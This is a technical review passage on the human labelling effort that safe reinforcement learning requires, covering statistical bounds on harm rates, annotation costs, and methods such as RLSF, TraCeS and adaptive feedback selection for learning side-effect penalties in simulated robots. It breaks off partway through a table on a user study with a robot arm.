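To show with 95% confidence that an agent does harm in fewer than 0.1% of episodes, a person has to judge about 3,000 episodes and find no harm in any of them. At 30 seconds per episode, that takes 25 hours. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 250 hours. If one episode is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of episodes judged, so the team needs about 4,700 episodes in total to establish the 0.1% bound.

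In the example above, a clean record in the final round of testing covers only 100 episodes, so the agent could still do harm in up to 3% of episodes. The 4,900 earlier judgements can't tighten this bound, because they concern earlier versions of the policy. The team would have to judge another 2,900 episodes of the finished agent.

Published tests are often much smaller than this. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a simulated racing car on people's judgements of short clips and tested each version on ten drives. One version never touched the grass, but a car that leaves the road in about a quarter of its drives could still complete ten clean drives by chance.

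The rule generously assumes that the episodes are independent and that the person never misses a violation. In the SafeLife test, the agent plays each of 100 fixed levels ten times, so a clean record would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar levels than a clean record on 1,000 different levels. If the person notices only 80% of violations, establishing the 0.1% bound takes 3,750 clean judgements instead of 3,000.

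Training data also takes more human judgement to collect when harm is rare. If harm occurs in one episode out of a thousand, people must judge about 120,000 episodes to find 120 examples of it, which takes 1,000 hours at 30 seconds per episode.

### How long a judgement takes

The thirty-second figure was an assumption, and recent measurements range from under two seconds to about seven minutes. The short times come from driving tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues timed people as they labelled single frames or compared two short clips. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators judged whether a planned route would create dangers that an expert driver's route avoids.

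The long times come from judging text. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators decide which of two chatbot replies was more harmless, and later asked them to explain their decisions aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators ranked two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. The final column of the table shows how long the 5,000 judgements in the example would take at each speed.

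| What the person judged | Source | Average time | Hours for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame of a driving game | Kazantzidis and colleagues | 1.7 s | 2.3 |
| A planned driving route | *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* | 5.3 s | 7.4 |
| Two short driving clips | Kazantzidis and colleagues | 7.1 s | 9.8 |
| Two short driving clips, with a safety reason | Kazantzidis and colleagues | 7.9 s | 10.9 |
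| Two chatbot replies | He and colleagues | 56 s | 78 |
| Two chatbot replies, with a spoken explanation | He and colleagues | 365 s | 507 |
| Two long answers | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 419 s | 582 |

Judging time depends mostly on how much a person has to watch or read, so a side effect visible in one frame takes less time to judge than one buried in a long record. Some of the figures also leave out part of a real working day, because He et al. removed pauses longer than 30 seconds and the team that timed the long answers dropped extreme values to reduce the influence of breaks.

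### What a judgement costs in money

Prices vary almost as widely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 5,000 human labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. About a quarter of that went to the platform that supplied the workers. A language model labelled the whole pool of nearly 26,000 comments for $28.

Comparisons between two chatbot replies cost more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of models that score chatbot replies, estimates 10 to 70 cents per comparison. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55, based on what another project paid its crowd workers in or before 2022. It reports one to two cents for a synthetic comparison, in which models wrote the conversations and judged them.

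None of these prices is for judging an agent's side effects, so they give only a rough idea of what that would cost. The 180,000 judgements in the thrifty project above would cost about $15,000 at the TikTok price, $126,000 at 70 cents each and $279,000 at $1.55 each. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but it would be a large sum for a university group that wants to compare a few penalties in a grid world.

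Human labelling is also slow, even when there is money to pay for it. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At 3,000 a week, the 5,000 judgements for one run would take them almost two weeks. Labelling each of the two million training steps that SafeLife agents needed to become competent would take nearly 13 years.

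### Waiting, disagreement and fatigue

A person can spend more time waiting than judging. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested one method that computed especially informative driving clips for a person to label. Each clip took more than three minutes to compute, while the person waited. The version with the best results used 75 clips, which meant about 242 minutes of waiting for 102 minutes of labelling. As an alternative, the team let the person drive the car in a learned simulator, a model that predicts the next frame from recordings of earlier drives. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips they needed.

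People also disagree about some comparisons more than others. Two people answered the same 600 questions about pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them, often because the simulated picture was unclear. When at least one clip showed unsafe driving, they disagreed on only 2% of the questions both answered. When both clips were safe and they had to choose the better one, they disagreed on 23%. This is encouraging for obvious side effects, such as a broken vase, but less so for subtle ones, such as a faint mark on a rug.

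Judgements about text seem to be less consistent, even when they concern harm. In the study by He and colleagues, three annotators judged each conversation, and an annotator's answer on harmlessness differed from the consensus about 20% of the time. Collecting three judgements per conversation reveals such differences but triples the cost of annotation.

Careless labelling mistakes are a separate problem, and correcting them can be well worth the time. When a classifier failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes fixing errors in its training labels and retrained it. The agent then died a twentieth as often.

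Some judgements also require preparation. Two of the researchers who helped to label the driving routes for *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* were inconsistent at first, especially on ambiguous cases. They improved after studying examples that showed what should count as an additional danger. The five seconds spent on each label do not include the work of choosing and explaining those examples.

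Asking people for feedback more often is an easy way to get more labels, but the additional labels may be less useful. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates beside a robot in virtual reality and rated whether it kept enough distance. Some gave feedback whenever they wanted, and others answered a prompt after every third delivery. The prompted group gave about nine answers each and the other group about five, with no measurable difference in mental effort or time per answer. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary answers were much more consistent with how safe people said they had felt. The prompt's timing may explain part of this, since it appeared just as the robot completed a delivery.

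There is little evidence on fatigue. Sessions in the virtual reality study lasted at most 15 minutes. He et al. let their annotators rest after every ten items because explaining decisions aloud was demanding, but did not formally measure their fatigue. Neither study can show how well people still judge a robot's behaviour after 40 hours of watching it carry boxes.

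## Learning a cost function from human labels and demonstrations

Once people have judged enough examples, a model trained on their judgements can supply a cost for every training step. The classifier that replaced the overseer in Pong worked this way, but the overseer had to label individual observations. Judging whole episodes takes far fewer labels, though a person who reports a broken vase at the end of an episode hasn't identified which of a thousand moves broke it.

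In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an algorithm that learns a cost function from human safety labels. The designer supplies the task reward and the limit on total cost. The learned cost is 1 for an unsafe state-action pair and 0 for a safe one. After each round of training, an evaluator watches some of the agent's new episodes, cut into segments of k steps, and marks a segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it, and safe otherwise. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected evaluators to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or go by an overall impression.

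### Why the exact likelihood fails on long segments

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the model's estimates of the probability that each step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the model's estimate for the whole segment is

p(segment) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

The textbook approach is to adjust the estimates until the evaluator's labels become as probable as possible. For a segment marked safe, this means minimising −Σ ln pₜ, which causes no trouble. For a segment marked unsafe, it means minimising

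−ln( 1 − p₁p₂…p_k )

Suppose the robot broke the vase somewhere in an episode of 1,000 steps, and the model rates every step as 99% safe. The model's probability that the whole episode was safe is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. It therefore correctly predicts an unsafe episode with near certainty, even though it gives the step that broke the vase the same rating as the other 999. The loss is almost zero, and its slope with respect to any one estimate is also about 0.00004, so training barely changes the estimates. If each estimate is 0.999999 instead, the slope is about 1,000, and one update can change the model far too much. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise the exact loss on whole episodes, the gradients, which are the slopes that training follows, quickly vanished or exploded.

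RLSF therefore minimises a surrogate. For unsafe segments it replaces 1 − p₁p₂…p_k with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), which turns the loss into

−Σ ln( 1 − pₜ )

Each step inherits the label of its segment, and the model learns to classify single steps. Many of these labels are wrong, since all 999 harmless moves in the episode with the broken vase count as unsafe. But harmless moves also appear in safe episodes, while the move that breaks the vase does not, so with enough data the model should learn to tell them apart. Chirra and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss.

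### A safe square next to the vase

The surrogate has a simple solution. Take one action in one state, and let d_g be how often it occurs in safe segments and d_b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. Its share of the loss is −d_g ln p − d_b ln(1 − p), which is smallest at

p = d_g / ( d_g + d_b )

RLSF sets the cost to 1 if p is below one half, and to 0 otherwise. A truly unsafe action never occurs in a safe segment, so its d_g is 0 and its cost is always 1. The only possible mistake is giving a safe action a cost of 1.

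Standing on the floor square beside the vase harms nothing, but clumsy robots often pass through it just before they knock the vase over. If 40 labelled episodes cross the square and the vase breaks in 30 of them, then p is 10/40, or 0.25, and the square gets a cost of 1. A skilled robot that crosses the square on every delivery without breaking the vase still incurs a cost of 1 per episode. Under a limit of 0.1, it would have to take a longer route.

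This error is the method's bias. Chirra and colleagues show that the learned cost of a policy exceeds its true cost by exactly the discounted number of visits it makes to safe states where d_b is larger than d_g. More data may shrink the bias, but only segments of length one are guaranteed to remove it. Another 25 safe crossings of the square would raise p to 35/65, or 0.54, and the square would then be classed as safe. But a robot that avoids the square never makes those crossings. Chirra and colleagues suspect this loop made their agent too cautious when they kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth.

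Because the bias can't be negative, a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. This guarantee assumes that every state has appeared in the feedback, since p is undefined for a state with no labels, and that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe state. Occasional slips would do little damage, because an unsafe action gets a cost of 0 only if the evaluator misses it in at least half of the segments that contain it. But a harm that the evaluator regularly fails to see could get a cost of 0.

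The guarantee also applies to the exact solution, while the experiments used a neural network that estimates costs for states nobody has judged. In one task with a limit of zero, a simple robot called Point had to move around a circle without crossing either of two boundaries. It still violated the limit in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run of an agent trained on the true cost.

### Which episodes to show the evaluator

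RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough novel states. To measure novelty, it multiplies each state, a list of numbers, by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so that similar states tend to get the same short code. A state is novel if its code has never appeared in an episode shown to the evaluator. This removes the need to schedule queries in advance. The agent visits many new states at first and fewer later, so the evaluator receives fewer episodes over time, and none once no novel episodes remain.

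Asking about novel episodes first means that a careful agent needs fewer labels than it did in Pong, because the evaluator stops seeing its safe behaviour once that becomes familiar. Chirra and colleagues also found that the model was less accurate on novel episodes, which supports this approach.

The method depends on what counts as new. The designer has to choose the length of the code, which determines how finely the method distinguishes states. Actions don't count towards novelty, because including them made performance worse. A new, harmful action in a familiar state therefore goes unnoticed unless it leads to a state that looks different.

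One comparison tested novelty sampling against four other schemes for choosing which episodes to label. The four schemes selected episodes either at random or by the model's uncertainty about them, and either spread the queries evenly over training or made more of them early on. Novelty sampling outperformed all four, using about 1,950 episodes on average, while each of the others had a budget of 2,000. Among the four, selecting by uncertainty worked better than selecting at random, and making more queries early worked better than spreading them evenly. Each result was averaged over only three random seeds. In a second comparison, on a pole-balancing task, the other schemes had a budget of 4,000 episodes and novelty sampling used about 3,600.

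### Results, and what the labels would have cost

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable penalty weight and was trained here on the true cost. RLSF came within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's performance in 7 of 11 simulated environments. The comparison favored PPO-Lagrangian because it used that method's best single run but RLSF's average. RLSF's weakest result was on a task where Point had to push a block past obstacles to a goal. It earned 2.68 on that task, compared with 6.00 for PPO-Lagrangian. Two other methods that learned from feedback mostly did much worse than RLSF, even though they received a label for every episode.

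All the labels in these experiments came from a script that simulated a human evaluator by looking up the true cost. The number of episodes shown to it ranged from about 650 to almost 7,900, and on some tasks one label per episode wasn't enough. In the tasks with obstacles, the robot touches an obstacle so briefly that a label for a long segment shows little about what made it unsafe. In the driving tasks, an untrained car is so dangerous that nearly every long segment would be unsafe. Chirra and colleagues therefore had the script label every state in both groups of tasks.

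The table gives the estimated time a person would have needed to label, assuming 30 seconds per episode and the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per state.

| Task | Episodes shown | Labels per episode | Total labels | Hours for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot, forbidden area | 647 | 1 | 647 | 5 |
| Point robot, circle | 890 | 1 | 890 | 7 |
| Two-legged robot, speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 | 35 |
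| Car on a blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 624,000 | 139 |
| Point robot, goal with obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million | 1,750 |

A small team could label the first three tasks by hand. Labelling the last of the five would take one person most of a working year, and it is the task most like a robot crossing a room with a vase in it.

### Moving the cost function to another robot

A cost function is separate from the policy, so a second agent can train on it without new labels. Chirra and colleagues tested this by learning a cost function with the Point robot and then using it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. They gave the cost function only readings from the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles. If it had also depended on Point's own speed and acceleration, its outputs might have been meaningless for a robot with a different body. They kept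 the cost function fixed while Doggo learned from scratch.

| Task | Measure | Trained on the true cost | Trained on Point's cost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

With the learned cost, Doggo earned 74% of its known-cost return on Circle and 83% on Goal, and committed slightly fewer violations on both. This is a good result for no new labels, but the returns were small. Point earned 24.65 on Goal with the learned cost, so Doggo was probably making little progress under either cost function, which makes this a weak test of the learned cost. The experiment also changed only the robot's body, so transferring a judgement to a different task, or reusing a whole safety policy instead of a cost function, needs separate evidence.

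### Too cautious or too bold

A later independent test shows how much the bias can matter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) reports results for RLSF trained on labelled segments in six robot tasks. On the Goal task, RLSF scored 5.78, compared with 23.50 for an agent trained on the true cost. On a button-pressing task, it scored −2.01 against 8.96 and used about a tenth of the cost it was allowed. Li and colleagues think the cause was probably the overestimated cost. Chirra and colleagues reported a high Goal score, but they used a label for every state and a looser limit, so the two results don't contradict each other.

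Learning from comparisons between episodes can produce the opposite error. The usual model learns to rank episodes correctly, but whether the average cost stays within a limit also depends on the size of each cost. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and a tenth, in which one collision led to several more, costs 200. The average is 29, which breaks a limit of 20. A model that estimates the bad episode's cost at 30 ranks all ten correctly but gives an average of 12. In the Goal task, an agent trained with the usual model had a true cost of 27 when the limit was 20.

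Li and colleagues correct this by adding a margin, so that their model has to score unsafe episodes well above the limit rather than just above it. During training, people periodically label a small batch of new episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Their agent earned 23.41 on Goal at a cost of 18.5. Too large a margin made the agent overcautious again. The method also assumes that the labels are correct.

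### Finding the step that caused the violation

RLSF copies a segment's label to every step in it, whereas *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) tries to identify which steps are responsible for a violation. *TraCeS* also doesn't assume that the designer knows the limit. The evaluator only reports whether an episode, or the part of it up to some checkpoint, has been acceptable. Low and colleagues assume that a violation can't be undone, which is true of a broken vase but not of a box that the robot pushes in front of a door and later moves away.

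Their model processes an episode in order and keeps a running estimate of the probability that no violation has happened yet. At each step it multiplies the estimate by a factor between 0 and 1, so the estimate never rises. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. If the estimate is 0.98 before the robot swings the box round and 0.20 afterwards, the factor is about 0.2 and the cost is 1.6. A step that leaves the estimate at 0.98 has a cost of 0, even in the same bad episode.

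Low and colleagues fit this long product, which Chirra and colleagues abandoned, directly to the labels. They keep the calculation stable by summing the logarithms of its factors and not letting any factor fall below e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009. Labels at checkpoints also help by narrowing down when a violation happened. If the evaluator accepts the first 20 steps but rejects the first 40, the violation happened in steps 21 to 40.

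The designer then chooses what share of episodes should be acceptable, for example 90%. Keeping the average total cost per episode below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, is enough to meet this target, and a standard constrained learning algorithm can enforce that limit. The limit is stricter than necessary, so it errs on the side of safety if the model's estimates are right. To save labels, *TraCeS* selects episodes for labelling whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size.

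Low and colleagues compared *TraCeS* with RLSF on eight tasks with a true cost limit of 25. They gave the limit to RLSF but not to *TraCeS*. A program again produced the labels. The average cost of *TraCeS* stayed under the limit in all eight tasks. It used fewer labelled episodes than RLSF in six tasks and more in both versions of the Point robot's circle task. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

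| Task | Labelled episodes, RLSF | Labelled episodes, *TraCeS* | Reward, RLSF | Reward, *TraCeS* | Cost, RLSF | Cost, *TraCeS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 3,244 | 5,830 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Car, circle | 7,479 | 4,005 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 33.8 | 11.3 |
| Four-legged robot | 9,036 | 4,657 | 2,221 | 2,885 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| Two-legged robot | 15,227 | 5,735 | 2,798 | 2,211 | 0.3 | 24.1 |

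*TraCeS* does not always outperform RLSF. The two-legged robot earned more reward with RLSF and almost never broke the rule, but RLSF needed nearly three times as many labelled episodes. The table counts episodes, but an episode with several checkpoints can take several judgements.

The cost that *TraCeS* learned tended to peak close to the moment when the true total crossed the limit, so it located violations from very coarse labels. It can still miss a contributing step, because the method assigns almost no cost to a step that is equally common in accepted episodes. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as a signal for training a policy and don't claim to recover the true ones.

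*TraCeS* also includes a small study in which a human evaluator watched a simulated two-legged runner and reported whether it fell within 150 steps. With only 100 labelled episodes per random seed, agents trained with *TraCeS* avoided falls more often than those trained with RLSF. At 30 seconds each, 100 labels take 50 minutes. However, falls are among the easiest harms to recognise, so the study doesn't show how well either method works when people would disagree about the labels.

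### Learning limits from demonstrations

People can also show an agent what is acceptable by doing the task themselves, so nobody has to watch an agent cause damage. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that if an expert passed up an easy way to earn more reward, it was probably forbidden.

Their algorithm needs the task's reward function and recordings of an expert. It first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the cost function. Then it looks for the cost function c that makes

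J_C(π) − J_C(π_E)

as large as possible, where π is the trained policy and π_E the expert's. In other words, it puts a cost on whatever the learner does and the expert does not. These two steps repeat. A robot that starts without any costs goes straight through the vase, the expert went around it, and the vase's square acquires a cost.

When it learns from only one task, this procedure tends to forbid too much. Suppose the expert carried the box along the north wall. A learner that explores will also try the middle of the room, the south wall and the space under the window, where the expert never went. The cost function that most sharply separates the learner's behavior from the expert's forbids every square off the expert's route. This would keep the next delivery safe, but it would also prevent a robot from reaching the window to water a plant.

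Demonstrations of other tasks in the same room help narrow down which areas are forbidden, so long as the same things are harmful in every task. An expert who waters the plant shows that the floor by the window is safe, and one who sweeps along the south wall shows that the floor there is safe too. A single cost function has to permit what all of these experts do. With more tasks, the forbidden area shrinks towards the places that every expert avoided despite having something to gain there.

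Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal. A cost function learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the goals. Learning ten cost functions separately and then combining them, either by averaging or by taking the highest cost for each square, did not work either. This is unsurprising, because floor that only one expert crossed looks forbidden in the other nine cost functions. When Kim and colleagues trained one cost function on all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls.

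Prior knowledge can replace additional tasks. In two simpler experiments, 20 demonstrations of one task were enough to recover a speed limit and a boundary almost exactly. The designers had told the algorithm that the cost was a linear function of the robot's speed or position. For a household robot, someone would need comparable knowledge of what can go wrong.

The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. To identify the true cost function uniquely, Kim and colleagues need as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of state and action. A room of 100 squares with four possible moves would require 400 experts. They also prove a weaker result that needs far less variety. If new tasks come from the same random source as the demonstrated ones, an agent that learns from enough demonstrated tasks will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks. The agent could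 still do serious harm on a rare task. The maze experiment doesn't test this result, because training included all ten goals.

The experts in these experiments were programs with access to the true costs. To imitate the mistakes human demonstrators would make, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions in the single-task experiments. The algorithm then no longer found the exact limits, but the agents it trained earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. Chirra and colleagues raise another problem with demonstrations in general, which is that a person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot with a very different body.

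Overcaution is still a problem in this line of work. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses it by scoring each action on expected reward and estimated safety together, so the agent may take a somewhat riskier step if the reward justifies it.

Like Kim and colleagues' method, theirs requires a known reward. Without one, an algorithm can't distinguish an expert who avoided the middle of the room because of the vase from one who had no reason to go there. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises this requirement and proposes learning instead from preferences that mix several unknown objectives. For example, people who judge a robot's work may be weighing speed, tidiness and safety at once.

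## Choosing what to ask people and in what form

A person who sees a robot heading for a vase can object to the move, show the robot a better one, or look at the vase. These responses take different amounts of effort and give the robot different information, so a designer with a fixed query budget has to decide both which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to ask for. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposed adaptive feedback selection, which makes both choices again in every round of questions. A revised version of the paper (2026) added tests with people.

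### One vase and several kinds of answer

In one simulated world, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10. Suppose a robot stands just to the left of a vase on a carpet and can move up, down, left or right. It plans to move right because that is the shortest way to its goal. Only this move breaks the vase, so the correct label is "mild" for right and "safe" for the other three moves.

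The robot converts every answer into these labels. When a person objects to a move without saying how bad it is, the robot records the move as severe.

| Format | What the person does | What the robot records | Demand on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes or no to one randomly chosen move | Right is severe, if the question is about that move | One quick answer |
| Approval with severity | Also says how bad a rejected move is | Right is mild, if the question is about that move | A quick answer and a judgement of degree |
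| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and chooses a better move, such as up | Up is safe, and the other three moves are severe | Constant attention |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two randomly chosen moves | The chosen move is safe and the other is severe | One comparison |
| Demonstration | Shows the robot a safe move, such as up | Right is severe, because it differs from the move shown | Performing the move |
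| Gaze | Looks at the scene | Moves that match the average direction of gaze are safe, and others are severe | No deliberate answer, but the robot must track the person's eyes |

Only approval with severity gives the carpet vase its correct penalty, and even then only one question in four is about the harmful move. Ranking labels a harmless move as severe in half of its questions here, because three of the six possible pairs of the four moves contain only harmless moves, and the person still has to pick one.

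A correction also leads the robot to treat two harmless moves, left and down, as unsafe. But it gives the robot a safe move, which is all it needs to get past the vase. In a variant, the person also states the severity. This corrects the penalty for moving right, but the robot still has no reason to think that left and down are safe.

Gaze takes the least effort and is the hardest to interpret. A robot that treats looking at an object as approval to move towards it would misread someone who stares at a vase out of worry.

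Anand and Saisubramanian compared most of these formats one at a time in simulation. Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest answers, but they require constant human guidance. As in Pong, the person has to watch the harmless moves too, so counting only the answers understates the effort. Demonstrations needed less guidance but were less effective. Both kinds of approval needed many more answers, and stating the severity made surprisingly little difference.

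Combining two formats often helped, but the best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task and after them in the vase world. A designer is unlikely to know the best order in advance, which is the main argument for letting the algorithm choose.

### What each format leaves out

An earlier comparison by Saisubramanian and colleagues shows where such differences come from. Their agents learned, on 15-by-15 grids, to push a box without dirtying a rug and to drive without splashing pedestrians. A program that knew the true penalties gave all the answers, up to 7,000 per agent.

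Corrections again needed the fewest answers when the agent could avoid all side effects. Strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, substantially reduced side effects after about 500 answers. Lenient approval rejects only severely harmful actions, so the agent never learned which actions were mildly harmful. More demonstrations did not always help, because demonstrations contain few examples of harm and no information about places the demonstrator never visits.

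The ranking of formats changed when every route to the goal did some damage. The agent then had to choose the least harmful route, and strict approval could not help because it assigns the same penalty to a smudge and a ruined rug. Demonstrations, which had done poorly before, now matched most of the other formats. Tests in which all harm is avoidable could therefore lead a designer to choose the wrong format for a cluttered house, where some damage may be unavoidable.

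Formats also differ in which parts of the environment they cover. Questions about randomly chosen states are spread across the whole grid, while corrections follow the robot's route and demonstrations follow the person's. Saisubramanian and colleagues also let agents explore a simulator that supplied the penalties. These agents mostly saw the area around their usual route, but that was often enough because it was the area they needed to cross.

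No question format could make up for a feature missing from the agent's description of the world. When the researchers removed the floor surface from that description, the agent couldn't distinguish pushing the box over the rug from pushing it over bare floor. It then received contradictory answers about what seemed to be the same action, and more questions would only have produced more contradictions.

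### Deciding where to ask

Adaptive feedback selection starts by grouping states with similar features into clusters. The vase world has three: no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor. The first round of questions is divided equally among the clusters. Later rounds include more questions about clusters where the algorithm's predictions were wrong.

To measure how wrong they were, the 2026 version compares the person's labels for a state with the model's predictions from before it saw them. It counts what share of the state's actions are safe, mild and severe under each, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

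D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(l) · ln( p(l) / q(l) )

where p(l) is the share of actions with label l according to the person, and q(l) is the share according to the model. The result is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the model predicted that all four moves were safe, but the person reported that one was severe. The person's shares are 0.75 safe and 0.25 severe, and the model's are 1 and 0. The divergence is infinite because the model gave no weight to severe moves and the person reported one. A program therefore has to replace the zeros with small numbers. If we give the model 0.01 each for mild and severe, the divergence is about 0.60.

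A cluster's information gain is the average divergence over the states sampled from it, and the algorithm divides the next questions among clusters in proportion to their gains. With ten questions and gains of 0.05 for empty floor, 0.35 for vases on carpet and 0.60 for vases on hard floor, the clusters get one, three and six questions. The empty floor's share would round down to zero, but every cluster gets at least one question. This minimum is sensible because the algorithm would otherwise stop checking any cluster whose estimated gain was low.

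Comparing shares can miss the model's mistakes, however. If the person says that moving right is severe and the model predicted that moving left was severe, both sets of shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is then zero, even though the model is wrong about both moves and the robot would break the vase. Comparing the labels action by action would avoid this.

### Deciding how to ask

Once it has chosen the states, the algorithm picks the format f with the highest score

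ψ(f) / ( V_f · C(f) ) + √( ln t / (n_f + ε) )

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the current round, and n_f is the number of times the person has answered in that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The square root gives a bonus to formats the algorithm has rarely used, so it keeps trying them.

Both versions of the paper call V_f the information gain of a format and describe the chosen format as the most informative. But V_f is in the denominator, so a higher value lowers the score. If V_f measured how much the robot learns, the rule would favour the least informative format.

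This puzzle mostly disappears because V_f is the average divergence between the person's labels and the model's predictions *after* the model has trained on those labels. A cluster's information gain uses the predictions from before training, so it measures how surprising the answers were, while V_f measures the error that remains. In the example above, suppose the retrained model predicts two safe actions, one mild and one severe. Its shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the divergence from the person's labels is about 0.30. Dividing by V_f makes sense because it favours formats whose answers the model can reproduce.

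Suppose a person answers approval questions 80% of the time at an effort of 1, and the remaining error is 0.4. The first part of the score is 0.8/(1 × 0.4), or 2. If the same person gives corrections only half the time at an effort of 2, but the remaining error is 0.1, it is 0.5/(2 × 0.1), or 2.5. Corrections score higher despite the extra effort.

However, a small remaining error doesn't prove that the robot has learned anything. If a person approves ten harmless moves that the model already considered safe, the error is zero and the score has no upper limit. The published algorithm also sets every V_f to zero at the start, which leaves the first part of the score undefined until the program has used each format. A more natural measure of a format's value would be how much training reduces the error, and that would belong in the numerator.

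Questioning stops when the budget runs out or, in the 2026 version, when the remaining divergence falls below a threshold. In simulation, stopping early gave results comparable to using a full budget of 400. But the threshold only tests whether the model matches the labels collected so far, so it can't reveal a harm that nobody has labelled.

### Fewer side effects, slower tasks

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated domains. In the first, a delivery robot crossed a city where driving over grass was a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles was a severe one. In the second, the vase world, every route did some damage. In the third, a robot pushed a box past hazard zones and could protect the box by wrapping it first, which took one extra step. The fourth was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars. Freeway used recordings of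 people's play and gaze, while a program simulated the answers in the other three domains.

The experiments compared adaptive selection with an agent that ignored side effects, an agent that knew all the penalties, and four other ways of asking. One always chose the format that took the person the least effort, one always chose the format the person was most likely to answer, and one kept the adaptive choice of format but picked states at random. The fourth, reward inference, chose formats according to an estimate of how rational the person's answers were. In every domain, adaptive selection had an average side-effect penalty similar to or lower than those of the other four methods.

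The table shows how this affected task performance in the three domains that both versions report. The numbers are average costs to reach the goal, so lower is better.

| Agent | City | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive selection, 2024 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive selection, 2026 | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
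| Knows all penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the city, the adaptive selection agent's cost was 79% higher than that of the agent that ignored side effects. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* concludes that the method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to accept for this environment. Much of the increase was unavoidable because the agent had to stay off the grass, and even the agent with full knowledge had a 42% higher cost than the one that ignored side effects. But adaptive selection's cost was 26% higher than the full-knowledge agent's, which suggests that it avoided some places it could safely have crossed.

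These agents added the penalty to the task cost, so nobody set a limit on how much slower they could get. Saisubramanian and colleagues set a limit, which they call slack. To find the smallest slack that allows a harmless plan, they remove every harmful action and solve the task again. If the best route takes 4 steps and the best harmless route takes 7, the slack is 3 steps. When no harmless route exists, the user has to decide how much delay to accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected task cost in their experiments.

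### Thirty people and a robot arm

All the simulated answers were accurate, but real ones may not be. For the 2026 version, 30 people taught a robot arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles. Each person first practised four question formats, with four questions in each, and rated how likely they were to answer in that format and how much effort it took. The algorithm needs these ratings to calculate its score, so a new user has to practise and rate the formats before the query budget starts.

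Each person then trained the arm in four ways. The penalties come from the researchers' own rules about which collisions were mild or severe. Workload is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the arm chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |
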